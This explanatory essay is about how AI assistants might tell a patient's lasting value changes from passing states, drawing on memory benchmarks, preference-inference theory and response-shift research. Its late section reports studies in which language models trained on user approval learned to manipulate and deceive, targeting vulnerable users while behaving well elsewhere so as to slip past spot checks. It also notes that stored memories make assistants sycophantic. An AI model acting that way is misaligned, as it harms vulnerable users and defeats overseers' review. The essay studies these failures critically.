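The survey is also a poor guide to how often serious illness changes people. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They rated things like spicy food, crowds and risk before and after experiences they had planned. A cancer diagnosis could easily change more than that, and the interviews with patients suggest it often does. The 17.5% figure also comes from ratings only two weeks apart, so it includes changes that may have faded within a month. Later surveys repeated the questions, so the published data could show how many faded.

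### Knowing about a change and acting on it

An assistant may recognise that a user's situation has changed and still behave as if it hadn't. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 pairs of remarks in which the second undermines the first without contradicting it. In one pair, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. Language models wrote the pairs, experts reviewed them, and the researchers hid them in long chat histories.

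They then asked three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another takes the old situation for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary request from the user, such as for a commuting plan for the week. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, but its results varied greatly:

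| Type of question | Both remarks about the same thing | Second remark about something related |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old situation | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old situation for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

When asked whether the old information was out of date, the model usually answered correctly. But when a question assumed the old information was still true, the model mostly answered as if it were. The broken leg belongs in the right-hand column because the model has to infer the effect on cycling from a remark about health. The model did worse on pairs that required this kind of inference, with all three types of question.

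The lawyer's case is similar. If her secretary asks the assistant to plan her route to promotion, the request is based on her old priority. An assistant could answer correctly when asked whether her priorities have changed and still write the plan. But many of the pairs concern facts such as where someone lives, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

Stored memories can also make an assistant too agreeable. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. When they added a user's mistaken belief before a factual question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. A note that the lawyer puts promotion first could similarly bias an assistant's answer when she asks whether people usually manage a long court trial during chemotherapy.

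Some of the questions concern preferences that the user has since revised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16.3% of these cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 22.0% to 48.6% when it used one of seven memory systems. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, followed the outdated preference in 56.2% of cases when it had the whole conversation, and some memory systems reduced that rate slightly.

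In Xiang and colleagues' tests, telling a model to be careful with memories helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered scores by 13 to 21 points when the model should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" usually made the results worse.

### When the patient states her values

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether models change their medical advice when they learn what a patient values. He gave four models two short cases based on real patient records, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. In some versions, the patient expressed a value, such as putting quality of life before length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

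Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the scale's four-point range. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match his index.) Where Basu had predicted a direction, the recommendations moved that way in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

We can't conclude that the models changed their advice too little. A model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative, so a maximum of four points is unrealistic. Sometimes one treatment is clearly best whatever the patient prefers, and no clinicians judged how far the advice should have moved. The study was a small pilot that ran each combination once, and the patients stated their values but never changed them. The study does show that an assistant's acknowledgement is poor evidence that it has used what the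 patient said. For example, the lawyer's assistant could tell her it understands her wish for quiet and still recommend the large case.

### How much of what people express is passing?

If people express very different values from one day to the next, an assistant should be slower to store any of them. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this variation with Chameleon, a collection of 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, who each wrote three posts in different forums. They extracted features from each post twice, once with word lists and once with a language model. A language model then used the features to fill in questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk as if it were the post's author.

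They calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from stable differences between people:

between-person share = trait variance / (trait variance + state variance + error variance)

The answer was 26% with one method and 28% with the other. Harry and colleagues attributed the rest to people's states, meaning how they expressed themselves in a particular context.

That remainder also contains all the measurement error, because the researchers estimated state and error together. If traits accounted for 26% of the variation, states for 24% and error for 50%, the calculation would still give 74% "within persons", although stable traits would matter slightly more than states. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) itself describes the figure as obtained "without removing measurement noise".

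The scores probably contain a lot of error. When the two methods scored the same posts on the same scale, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.71 when the researchers compared whole profiles of 26 scores. But two methods could produce similar profiles because most people score higher on kindness than on gambling, even if they don't identify the same people as unusually kind.

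Having only three posts per person adds another problem. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences between people's averages inflate the between-person share. An average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. If the researchers made no correction for this, completely random scores would give a between-person share of

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

which is very close to what they found. They argue that noise can't explain their results, since posts in a forum about depression, for example, scored higher on anxiety-related traits. That is good evidence that context affects how people write, but it doesn't tell us what share of their values is passing.

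The researchers also concluded that language models are "state-blind". They gave three older models questions along with one of six psychological profiles, such as an anxious or ambitious person, and found that the answers varied little between profiles. However, they had told the models to answer as that person, not to help a user in that state. An assistant could be bad at acting anxious and still notice that a user is frightened.

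Reward models, which score answers during training, reacted to the profiles inconsistently. When the profile described a distressed user, one model scored the same answer higher and another scored it lower. The second model lowered its scores about as much for every other profile, so it may have been reacting to the presence of a profile rather than to distress. Either way, a developer who trained an assistant on these scores could not count on it learning to respond well to a frightened patient.

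### Interests that expire

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the second error. It uses 200 simulated users built from more than a million anonymised social media interactions, and separates lasting preferences from short-term interests that may expire, such as those connected with a trip or a medical consultation. It also tests whether an assistant avoids personalising an answer when doing so would be outdated or inappropriate. Adding a memory system had mixed effects on this, sometimes opposite ones in different models.

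Jiang and colleagues count evidence to decide which of a user's interests are lasting. An explicit action, such as a like or a comment, earns one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering over a post, earns half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needs only 3. They treat isolated contradictions as noise.

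These rules suit people who scroll past thousands of posts a month, but they could fail a patient. The lawyer may say only once that she wants to be at home, which would not qualify even as a short-term interest. Someone who spends a month searching for information about nausea could meet the standard for a lasting preference. The data also cover only 30 days, so a high count shows only that an interest was frequent during that month.

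A direct test of the second error would have to run until the passing state ended. The user with the broken leg should stop getting cycling routes for a while, but the leg will probably heal, and then the old memory will be useful again. Chao and colleagues test only a single change and do not return to the user months later, so an assistant that permanently deleted the love of cycling could still get full marks.

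The timing matters because a change in wishes can be temporary, as it mostly was for the older Americans who wanted less treatment after a hospital stay. An assistant that updated its notes two weeks after they came home would have been right then but wrong by the next yearly interview. To catch that mistake, researchers would have to question the assistant at both points, without telling it in between that the user had recovered.

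## What evidence would separate a lasting change from a passing state?

At least four things affect what the lawyer tells her assistant on a given day. If she answers with a number, we can write

answer = priority + state + standard + noise

Her *priority* is how much she wants the thing in question, and it changes over months. Her *state* is the effect of pain, fear, a bad night or good news, which lasts for hours or days. Her *standard* is how she uses the scale, such as how keen she has to be before she calls it an 8. *Noise* is anything that affects only one answer, like misreading the question. People don't literally add these up, but the equation shows why the task is hard. The assistant gets one number and has to work out one of the four quantities behind it.

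### Several explanations for one answer

Suppose the lawyer rated her wish to take on a large case at 8 out of 10 before her illness. On the afternoon when she asks for quiet days, she rates it at 3. Here are some ways to explain the fall of 5 points:

| Explanation | Priority | State | Standard | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares less about court | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She is exhausted after chemotherapy | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
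| She now saves high scores for things she would drop everything for | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Some of each | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

All of these fit equally well. Asking the same question ten more times that afternoon would average out the noise, but the other three parts would be the same in every answer. The assistant needs observations in which one part changes and the others stay the same.

If the assistant asks the patient again a few minutes later in different words, only the noise in her answers has had time to change. If she says 3 again, the noise is probably small. The assistant can then ask on a day when she is rested and free of pain, so that her state is different. If she then says 5, her state accounted for 2 points of the drop from 8 to 3.

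To measure how much her standard has changed, the assistant needs her past and present ratings of something that has stayed the same. Suppose she once rated a written description of a colleague's enthusiasm at 7 and now rates the same description at 6, on both good and bad days. The change in her standard then accounts for 1 point of the drop, and the other 2 points are a fall in her priority.

These steps only work if the new standard lowers all her ratings by the same amount, the better day isn't an unusually good one, her priority stays the same between the two days, and the original 8 is typical of her.

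### Why choices alone do not settle it

The assistant could instead ask her to choose between the large case and a quiet month. Her rating standard would then matter much less, because she applies it to both options. But her state still affects the choice, and the assistant now also doesn't know how she gets from what she wants to what she chooses.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how she acts on those wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents her wants, and a planner *p*, which turns them into behaviour. We observe only the result, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

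One of their examples needs only two minus signs. Define a planner −*p* that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A lawyer who longs for court but always picks what she wants least would make exactly the same choices in every situation as one who longs for home and always picks what she wants most. Watching for longer therefore doesn't help to tell them apart. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, since the two are about equally simple.

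We would dismiss the perverse lawyer at once, because we assume people don't consistently choose what they least want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The same is true of the assumption that severe pain or fresh shock distorts what people choose. That assumption is reasonable, and it is why asking on a better day is informative. But someone who thinks people see what really matters when they are in pain would draw the opposite conclusion from the same answers.

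Fitting past choices perfectly is therefore a weak test of an assistant. Suppose the lawyer declines nine invitations out of ten. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that we can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Here the rewards are log 0.9 = −0.11 for declining and log 0.1 = −2.30 for accepting. A standard model, in which the chance of an action is proportional to *e* raised to its reward, then reproduces these frequencies exactly. But the rewards only restate how often she declined, so we cannot use them to predict whether she would still decline if her pain were under control.

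According to the same paper, experiments in different environments may help to identify the true rewards. An assistant doesn't need to arrange these, because the lawyer's good and bad days already provide different conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, but the lawyer's answers across those days are at least informative if the assistant also makes an assumption about how pain affects choices.

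If what a patient wants can change over time, the ambiguity in inferring it can arise again at every step, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. One remedy it proposes is to prefer explanations in which the rewards, here the patient's values, change as rarely as possible. That would keep an assistant from inferring a new set of values from each bad afternoon. It would also make the assistant slow to recognise a real change, and the data alone can't determine how slow it should be.

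### Judging the same case again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how unstable choices affect the AI models that learn from them. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about 45 hours apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people would not remember them.

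On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers more often when a case involved more trade-offs, and when it was a close call given how they usually weighed the considerations.

The researchers measured *response stability* as

times the participant gave their more common answer / times they saw the case

A score that ignores the order of answers cannot distinguish a lasting change from indecision. Someone who chooses patient A the first five times and patient B the next five scores 0.5, as does someone who tosses a coin and gets five of each. The order would distinguish them, because a person who changed once would usually give the same answer twice within a session.

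Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. *Model stability* is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two sessions' models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Low values suggest that the person has begun to weigh the features differently. But a model fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise, so two sessions can produce different models even if the person hasn't changed. Stability was lower between sessions that were further apart, which is better evidence of real drift, although the correlation was only −0.12.

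The researchers divided participants at the median of each measure and suggested what might be happening in each group:

| Group | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable responses and model | 147 | They relied more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable responses, unstable model | 49 | The same, from a more complicated starting point |
| Unstable responses, stable model | 55 | Little; they kept weighing many features |
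| Unstable responses and model | 153 | The weights they gave to features shifted considerably |

People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they cared about, or may have got tired and taken a shortcut. An AI model should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases. The least stable group may have had changing priorities or may have answered partly at random. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's total shift in weights rose strongly from session to session (a correlation of 0.74), but they calculated it by adding up the squared changes between sessions, and that sum can only rise, even if the changes are pure noise.

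Instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained separately on each participant's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. With a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse than the separate networks for every group. Networks trained on one session of the least stable group's answers also tended to get worse the further ahead they predicted.

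If a person has really changed, a developer should give recent choices more weight, but if the choices are noisy, averaging over many of them is better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why someone changed, and that developers also need to know people's reasons. Their participants were members of the public judging strangers over a week or so, so the figures don't measure how often a patient's priorities change, but a patient's choices would be just as hard to interpret.

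### Clinical methods as questions

An assistant can turn clinical researchers' methods for detecting response shift into questions for the lawyer, and ask a few at a time, weeks apart.

| Method | What the assistant could ask | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed case | "A colleague spends two days a week in court and is home by six. How quiet is that life, from 0 to 10?" | Standard |
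| Shared points | "If you had 100 points to divide among the things that matter to you, how would you divide them?" | Priority |
| Re-rating the past | "Thinking back to last spring, how much did promotion matter to you then?" | Standard |
| A better day | "What would you like next week to look like?" | State |
| Her own explanation | "What makes that important at the moment?" | The reason for a change |

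The fixed case directly tests what the lawyer means by "quiet". If she gave that colleague's life a 4 last year and gives it an 8 now, she may be using the word for what she used to call a normal week. But people don't rate fixed cases consistently. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) had 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate 16 descriptions of hypothetical patients, and 93 of them rated the same descriptions again three to six months later. Agreement between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

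The ratings mostly moved in no consistent direction. The standard deviation of the changes was between 16 and 28 points on a 100-point scale, so a one-point change out of ten, like the one in the lawyer's rating of her colleague's enthusiasm, would mean very little. Participants also thought aloud as they rated, but their comments did not show whether they had changed how they judged.

*Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* reports the opposite result, that patients' ratings changed only slightly over time. Its descriptions covered several aspects of health at once, and the researchers reminded patients to identify with the person described. Topp and colleagues had tried descriptions that covered everything, but people found them too long and complex. An assistant would do best with short descriptions of people in situations the lawyer knows well. It should also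 use several, since averaging the changes in four ratings halves the random variation if the changes are independent.

Dividing points makes the lawyer weigh one area against another, which a general question about her wishes doesn't. But the fixed total and her mood that day can both distort the result, as Sébille and colleagues warn. In conversation, the assistant might also skew the result by suggesting the areas. If it offers "work, home and comfort", a tired user may divide her points among those three and never mention her children's future.

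Re-rating the past works like the then-test and also depends on the patient's memory. If the lawyer says that promotion never mattered much, she may be applying a new standard or misremembering how much it mattered. The assistant has her old note, but it should ask what she remembers before showing it to her. Otherwise she may adjust her answer to fit the note, or explain away the difference.

The most direct way to test whether a change is a passing state is to ask the patient again on a better day. The wording matters, because a question like "Do you still only want quiet days?" invites a yes. Relief after a good scan is also a passing state, so the assistant should ask on both good and bad days and note which kind of day each answer came from. Some patients will have no better days, and the assistant should not treat their wishes as provisional while it waits for one.

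A patient's own explanation can show whether a wish depends on something that will end. "I can't face anything until the scan" suggests a passing state, while "I may not have many summers left with my children" gives a reason that is likely to persist. Sébille and colleagues include a useful interview question about whether the patient would have given the same answer if asked at the earlier time.

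People do not always know how they decide. In the kidney study, participants with stable responses based their choices on few features but reported that more had influenced them. Leading questions make such accounts even less accurate.

### How much a repetition is worth

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.3 to the lawyer's wish for quiet being a lasting change, and 0.7 to its being passing. When the subject comes up again, she will repeat the wish with probability 0.8 if it is lasting and 0.25 if it is passing. Bayes' rule says that each repetition multiplies the odds of a lasting change by

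0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2

The odds start at 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. One repetition raises them to 1.37, a probability of 1.37/2.37 = 0.58. Two repetitions raise the probability to 0.81, and three raise it to 0.93. If she doesn't repeat the wish, the odds are instead multiplied by 0.2/0.75 = 0.27. One repetition followed by one failure to repeat therefore leaves the probability at about 0.27, slightly below the initial 0.3.

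This calculation assumes that the remarks are far enough apart for a passing state to end between them. If she makes all three in one bad week, the same pain or fear may be behind each of them. If a passing wish has a 0.75 chance of coming up again during that week, each repetition multiplies the odds that the change is lasting by only 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07.

| Repetitions | Weeks apart | In one bad week |
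|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

If she repeats the wish twice in the bad week and once more a month later, when she feels well, the probability is 0.61. Nearly all of the increase comes from the last remark. An assistant therefore needs to note the date and circumstances of each remark, because counting them alone would give all three the same weight.

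The starting probability also matters. Three well-spaced repetitions raise it from 0.1 to 0.78, or from 0.5 to 0.97. There is no good way to choose the starting value for this patient. As a rough comparison, 28% of the palliative care patients described by Psychiatric News had a will to live that clearly rose or fell during their stay, but will to live is different from a preference for home over work.

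Repetition also can't show whether her priorities have changed or only her use of the word "quiet". Suppose the 0.3 consists of 0.2 for a new priority and 0.1 for a lasting new use of the word. Either would lead her to repeat the sentence for months, so after three repetitions their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.31, still a ratio of two to one. Only asking her what she means by "quiet" would distinguish them.

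These numbers are all illustrative, and no one has validated such a model in patients. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes telling passing preferences from lasting ones as a question that is still open for developers of assistants.

### Statistical models and the data they need

Researchers can estimate the parts of an answer from data instead of assuming figures like 0.8 and 0.25, but the models for this require much more data than most patients could provide.

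| Model | Data it needs | Main difficulty with one patient |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model | A long series of regular ratings from one person | Even 100 ratings may be too few |
| Change-point detection | A run of ratings both before and after the change | It can miss gradual changes |
| Latent state-trait model | Several questions on several occasions, usually from many people | It mainly describes the group |

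A state-space model separates a lingering state from noise by how long each lasts. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, use

rating today = average + state today + noise

state today = φ × state yesterday + new influences

If φ is 0.8, four-fifths of today's mood carries over to tomorrow. If φ is zero, none of it does, and moods can't be distinguished from noise in the model, because noise never carries over. What counts as noise therefore depends on how often the researchers collect ratings. A snack's effect on mood may last from one minute to the next, but in daily ratings it is part of the noise.

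Schuurman and colleagues tested the model on simulated data. With 100 ratings, a common fitting method often estimated the noise as zero, although the data contained noise. The method still gave an impossible or zero estimate for the noise or the state in nearly 30% of data sets with 200 ratings and nearly 13% with 500. A Bayesian method worked better. When the researchers applied the model to the daily moods of eight women, measurement error made up 30% to 50% of the variation in each woman's moods.

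Ignoring that error makes moods seem to fade too quickly. If 40% of the variation is noise and the true φ is 0.8, a model without a noise term will estimate φ at about (1 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.48. An assistant using that estimate would conclude that only 3% of a bad mood remains after five days, when a third does. It would then treat a repeated wish as fresh evidence too soon.

This version of the model also assumes that the person's average never changes, so it cannot represent a lasting change. The model in *Simultaneous detection of gradual and abrupt structural changes in Bayesian longitudinal modelling* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lets both the average and the size of the fluctuations change, either gradually or in sudden jumps. A change must persist over several occasions to count as structural, so one unusually high test score would not qualify. The data came from 160 students who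 rated their well-being up to six times a day for 56 days, a schedule that few people with advanced cancer would tolerate.

Change-point detection tries to identify when a series of ratings moves to a new level. It suits sudden changes, such as one after a diagnosis, better than gradual ones. *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*, a toxicology paper, tested one method on simulated data in which the average rose gradually by two standard deviations. When only ten observations followed the rise, the method missed it in almost 30% of runs. It almost never detected a change when the observations became more variable but their average stayed the same, so it could miss a patient's wishes beginning to vary more widely.

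Frequent ratings sometimes let researchers detect a change in one person early. *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* followed five patients for three months, and one patient's suicidal thoughts gradually became more severe. A chart that flags ratings outside a person's usual range detected this rise on day 43, about eight weeks before the ratings levelled off. However, the chart could not show on day 43 whether the rise would last.

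Latent state-trait models use several questions on each occasion. If the lawyer answers three questions about work on the same afternoon, her mood affects all three answers, but misreading a question affects only that answer. The trait, or stable part, is what the answers share across all the days, and the state is what they share on one day but not on others. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* gives the share of variance due to each. If the trait accounts for 50 units of variance, the state for 30 and error for 20, the trait's share is 0.5 and the state's is 0.3. Harry and colleagues had no separate estimate of error for their Reddit users.

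"State" here covers everything specific to an occasion. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* explains that if researchers don't record people's situations, the state part includes the effects of those situations. The model could show that the lawyer's answers differ on Thursdays, but not that she has chemotherapy that day.

*Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research* (Usami, Todo and Murayama, 2019) describes a related model that separates a stable trait, lingering deviations from it and one-off error. This is close to what the lawyer's assistant needs, but the model requires at least two variables measured on at least four occasions, and it often cannot produce sensible estimates when each variable is measured with only one question. Researchers could fit such models to data from many patients to learn how long passing states usually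 last, and developers could use the results to decide how long an assistant should wait between questions.

### Simpler rules in assistants

Developers have to decide how far back an assistant should look. *LATTE* (2026) shows that the average of a user's past states can predict the next one better than the latest state does, if the user's preferences drift slowly compared with the noise. Suppose there are five past ratings, and preferences drift by *g* points per occasion in one direction. The expected squared errors are

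latest rating: *g*² + noise variance

average of five: 9*g*² + noise variance / 5

The average lags three occasions behind, and squaring that lag gives the 9, but the average is much less noisy than the latest rating. It is more accurate as long as *g*, the change per occasion, is less than about a third of the noise's standard deviation. If a user's preferences are changing faster than that, the latest rating is the better guide.

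*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a recent average of a user's behaviour with one that gives gradually less weight to older behaviour. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the software can revise the user's stored memories. This would catch a real change in the lawyer's priorities, but a bad enough week would also trigger it. Whether the change lasts becomes clear only later, when the averages either settle at a new level or return to the old one.

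*HyperTrace* (2026) instead keeps short-term beliefs about what a user wants now and gradually consolidates them into long-term memory. This structure is sensible for the problem, but the system learns from explicit choices between alternatives and does not directly infer preferences from spoken criticism or unobserved behaviour, so it would learn little from a remark like the lawyer's.

Jiang and colleagues suggest treating a short burst of interest as an episode until later evidence reinforces it. In their data, users kept returning to 77% of their interests, while 13% faded and only 1% were short bursts. These were interests on social media, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a patient's new wish will last.

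### Lasting and endorsed

If the lawyer still asks for quiet days after several months, on good days and bad, and without prompting, her new priority is very probably lasting. That does not show that she endorses it. Someone whose depression goes untreated for two years may turn down every invitation and answer all the assistant's questions consistently, yet wish she still cared about her work. A patient may also fully endorse a passing wish, such as wanting to be left alone on the day of a scan. To find out whether a patient endorses a change, the assistant would have to ask another question, such as whether she is glad it happened.

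## What if the assistant helped to cause the change?

Suppose the lawyer has been asking for quiet days for months and says she is glad she stopped caring about promotion. During those months, her assistant turned down invitations, suggested rest and praised her for saying no, because she rated such replies highly. Her new priority may well last, and she endorses it. But the assistant may have helped to produce both the priority and her endorsement, so neither shows that the assistant has treated her well.

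### How training can reward influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI system could come to do this without anyone intending it. The paper starts with a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s*′. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which never changes, scores each step. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

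Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change by adding a cognitive state θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. The system's actions influence θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The person can therefore give the same step a low score before she changes and a high score afterwards. Developers must decide which of these scores to count before they can have the system maximize the total.

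In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first theory and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later theory +100. If the total uses Bob's values at the time of each step, it is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, training therefore favours converting him.

Recommender systems have roughly this objective if developers train them to maximise clicks over a long period. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for cases where a person can move from one reward function to another but not back. If the person's average score could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Making the system plan only for the short term does not reliably prevent this, because some kinds of influence raise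 the score immediately. For example, a system that ignores the future will choose clickbait because it gets clicks now, even though it reduces trust later.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, later found this kind of behaviour in language models. They trained models on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). We don't know how easily this would happen with real patients, but frightened and exhausted people could plausibly be among the vulnerable users.

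### Physiotherapy or lower expectations

Suppose a patient's physical function is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she rates it 4. Her assistant can arrange physiotherapy that raises her function to 6, which she will rate 6. Or it can encourage her to expect less, until she rates a function of 4 as 7. Training the assistant on her satisfaction favours lowering her expectations, because that produces the higher rating.

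However, those two ratings use different standards. Suppose the change is pure recalibration, so that she now rates any level of function 3 points higher. We can then score both outcomes by both standards:

| Outcome | By her earlier standard | By her later standard | The rating she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy, function 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Lower expectations, function 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

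Physiotherapy is 2 points better by either standard. The training goes wrong because it compares a 6 on the old standard with a 7 on the new one. Carroll and colleagues note that scoring each moment by the standards a person holds at the time can give the wrong answer even when all the standards she might hold rank the options the same way, as they do here. If expecting less also made her happier, that would be a real benefit, but her ratings of her function don't measure happiness.

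A then-test would reveal the problem in this case. Using her new standard, she would re-rate her earlier function as 7, so the adjusted change would be 7 − 7 = 0, compared with 6 − 4 = 2 after physiotherapy. But if a developer trained the assistant on adjusted change, the assistant could raise its score by convincing her that she had been worse off than she really was.

The choice is harder when the assistant changes a patient's priorities. The lawyer's earlier priorities favour a week in court, and her later ones favour a week at home. Even if she is well enough to work, training on satisfaction still slightly favours changing her priorities, because a week at home totals 6.5 under her later priorities, while a week in court totalled 6.2 under her earlier ones.

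### Eight ways to decide whose standards count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that developers could give a system whose user's values may change. They found that each one permits unwanted influence or is too cautious, and some have both faults.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's score by her standards at that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
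| Final reward | The whole period's score by her standards at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The whole period's score by her standards at the start | Can lock in old priorities or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The score by the standards she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on those standards, and may still influence her |
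| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her standards to develop as they would have anyway | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step alone | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The score by standards that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead her away from them |
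| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction by every standard she could have, which no other such policy improves on | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

Initial reward has perhaps the least obvious weakness. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that follows his initial wishes urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is. An assistant that kept following the lawyer's note about promotion could do much the same.

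ParetoUD works well for the physiotherapy patient. Physiotherapy is better than doing nothing by both of her standards, while lowering her expectations doesn't change her function. Constrained real-time reward also allows physiotherapy, but only if it doesn't affect her standards. If she starts to expect more as she recovers, the treatment counts as influence and the rule forbids it. Myopic reward could reject physiotherapy because the first week hurts.

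ParetoUD doesn't help with the lawyer's choice between court and home. Whichever of the two weeks she would have without the assistant, moving her to the other would be worse by one of her two sets of priorities, so ParetoUD requires the assistant to leave things as they are.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and they think AI assistants might too.

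### When a new perspective is part of the treatment

Health workers sometimes deliberately change how patients see their lives. Self-management courses, for example, teach people with chronic diseases to understand and handle their condition. *Change of perspective* (Osborne, Hawkins and Sprangers, 2006) argues that response shift is a valuable outcome of such courses, even though it makes them harder to evaluate.

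The researchers interviewed 39 participants about their answers to a nine-item questionnaire. In 31% of the answers, participants had realised that they were worse off before the course than they had thought, and in 20% that they had been better off. Another 32% showed no shift, and the researchers could not classify the other 17%.

So the most common shift was not towards being more easily satisfied. A woman who discovers that she had been coping badly with her pain has learned something true, and may now expect more of herself and her doctors. In *Response Shift*, an earlier summary of the research, Hawkins and Osborne (2005) add that before-and-after scores can hide even a large benefit to an individual. An assistant trained on those scores would get little reward for this kind of teaching.

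The interviews show that people's perspectives changed, but that this was valuable is the researchers' own judgement. Sprangers and colleagues later called adaptation the proper purpose of such treatments, and it is also a better aim for an assistant. An assistant can legitimately help a patient live well with a function of 4, but it should not aim to get her to rate that function 7.

### Help or manipulation?

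People who sign up for a self-management course know it is meant to change how they deal with their illness, but the physiotherapy patient didn't agree to anything like that. Her approval afterwards can't replace consent, because the influence may have produced that approval, as it did with Bob. The assistant should ask her beforehand whether she wants help getting used to her limits, help overcoming them, or both.

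Honest influence still works when the patient knows about it. A nurse can openly suggest comparing today with last month instead of with life before the illness, and explain that many patients find this easier. But if an assistant kept mentioning failed treatments so that the patient would stop asking about physiotherapy, it would have to hide what it was doing.

Much depends on whether she has a better option. If physiotherapy can't help her, her function will be 4 either way, so expecting less leaves her no worse off by her earlier standard and may spare her a lot of frustration. If the lawyer is too ill for court, she will be at home whatever she thinks of it, and it is kind to help her value that time. But the assistant may be wrong about what is possible, and it can make her options seem more limited than they are. Philosophers dispute the authority of adaptive preferences, which people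 form by adjusting to limited options.

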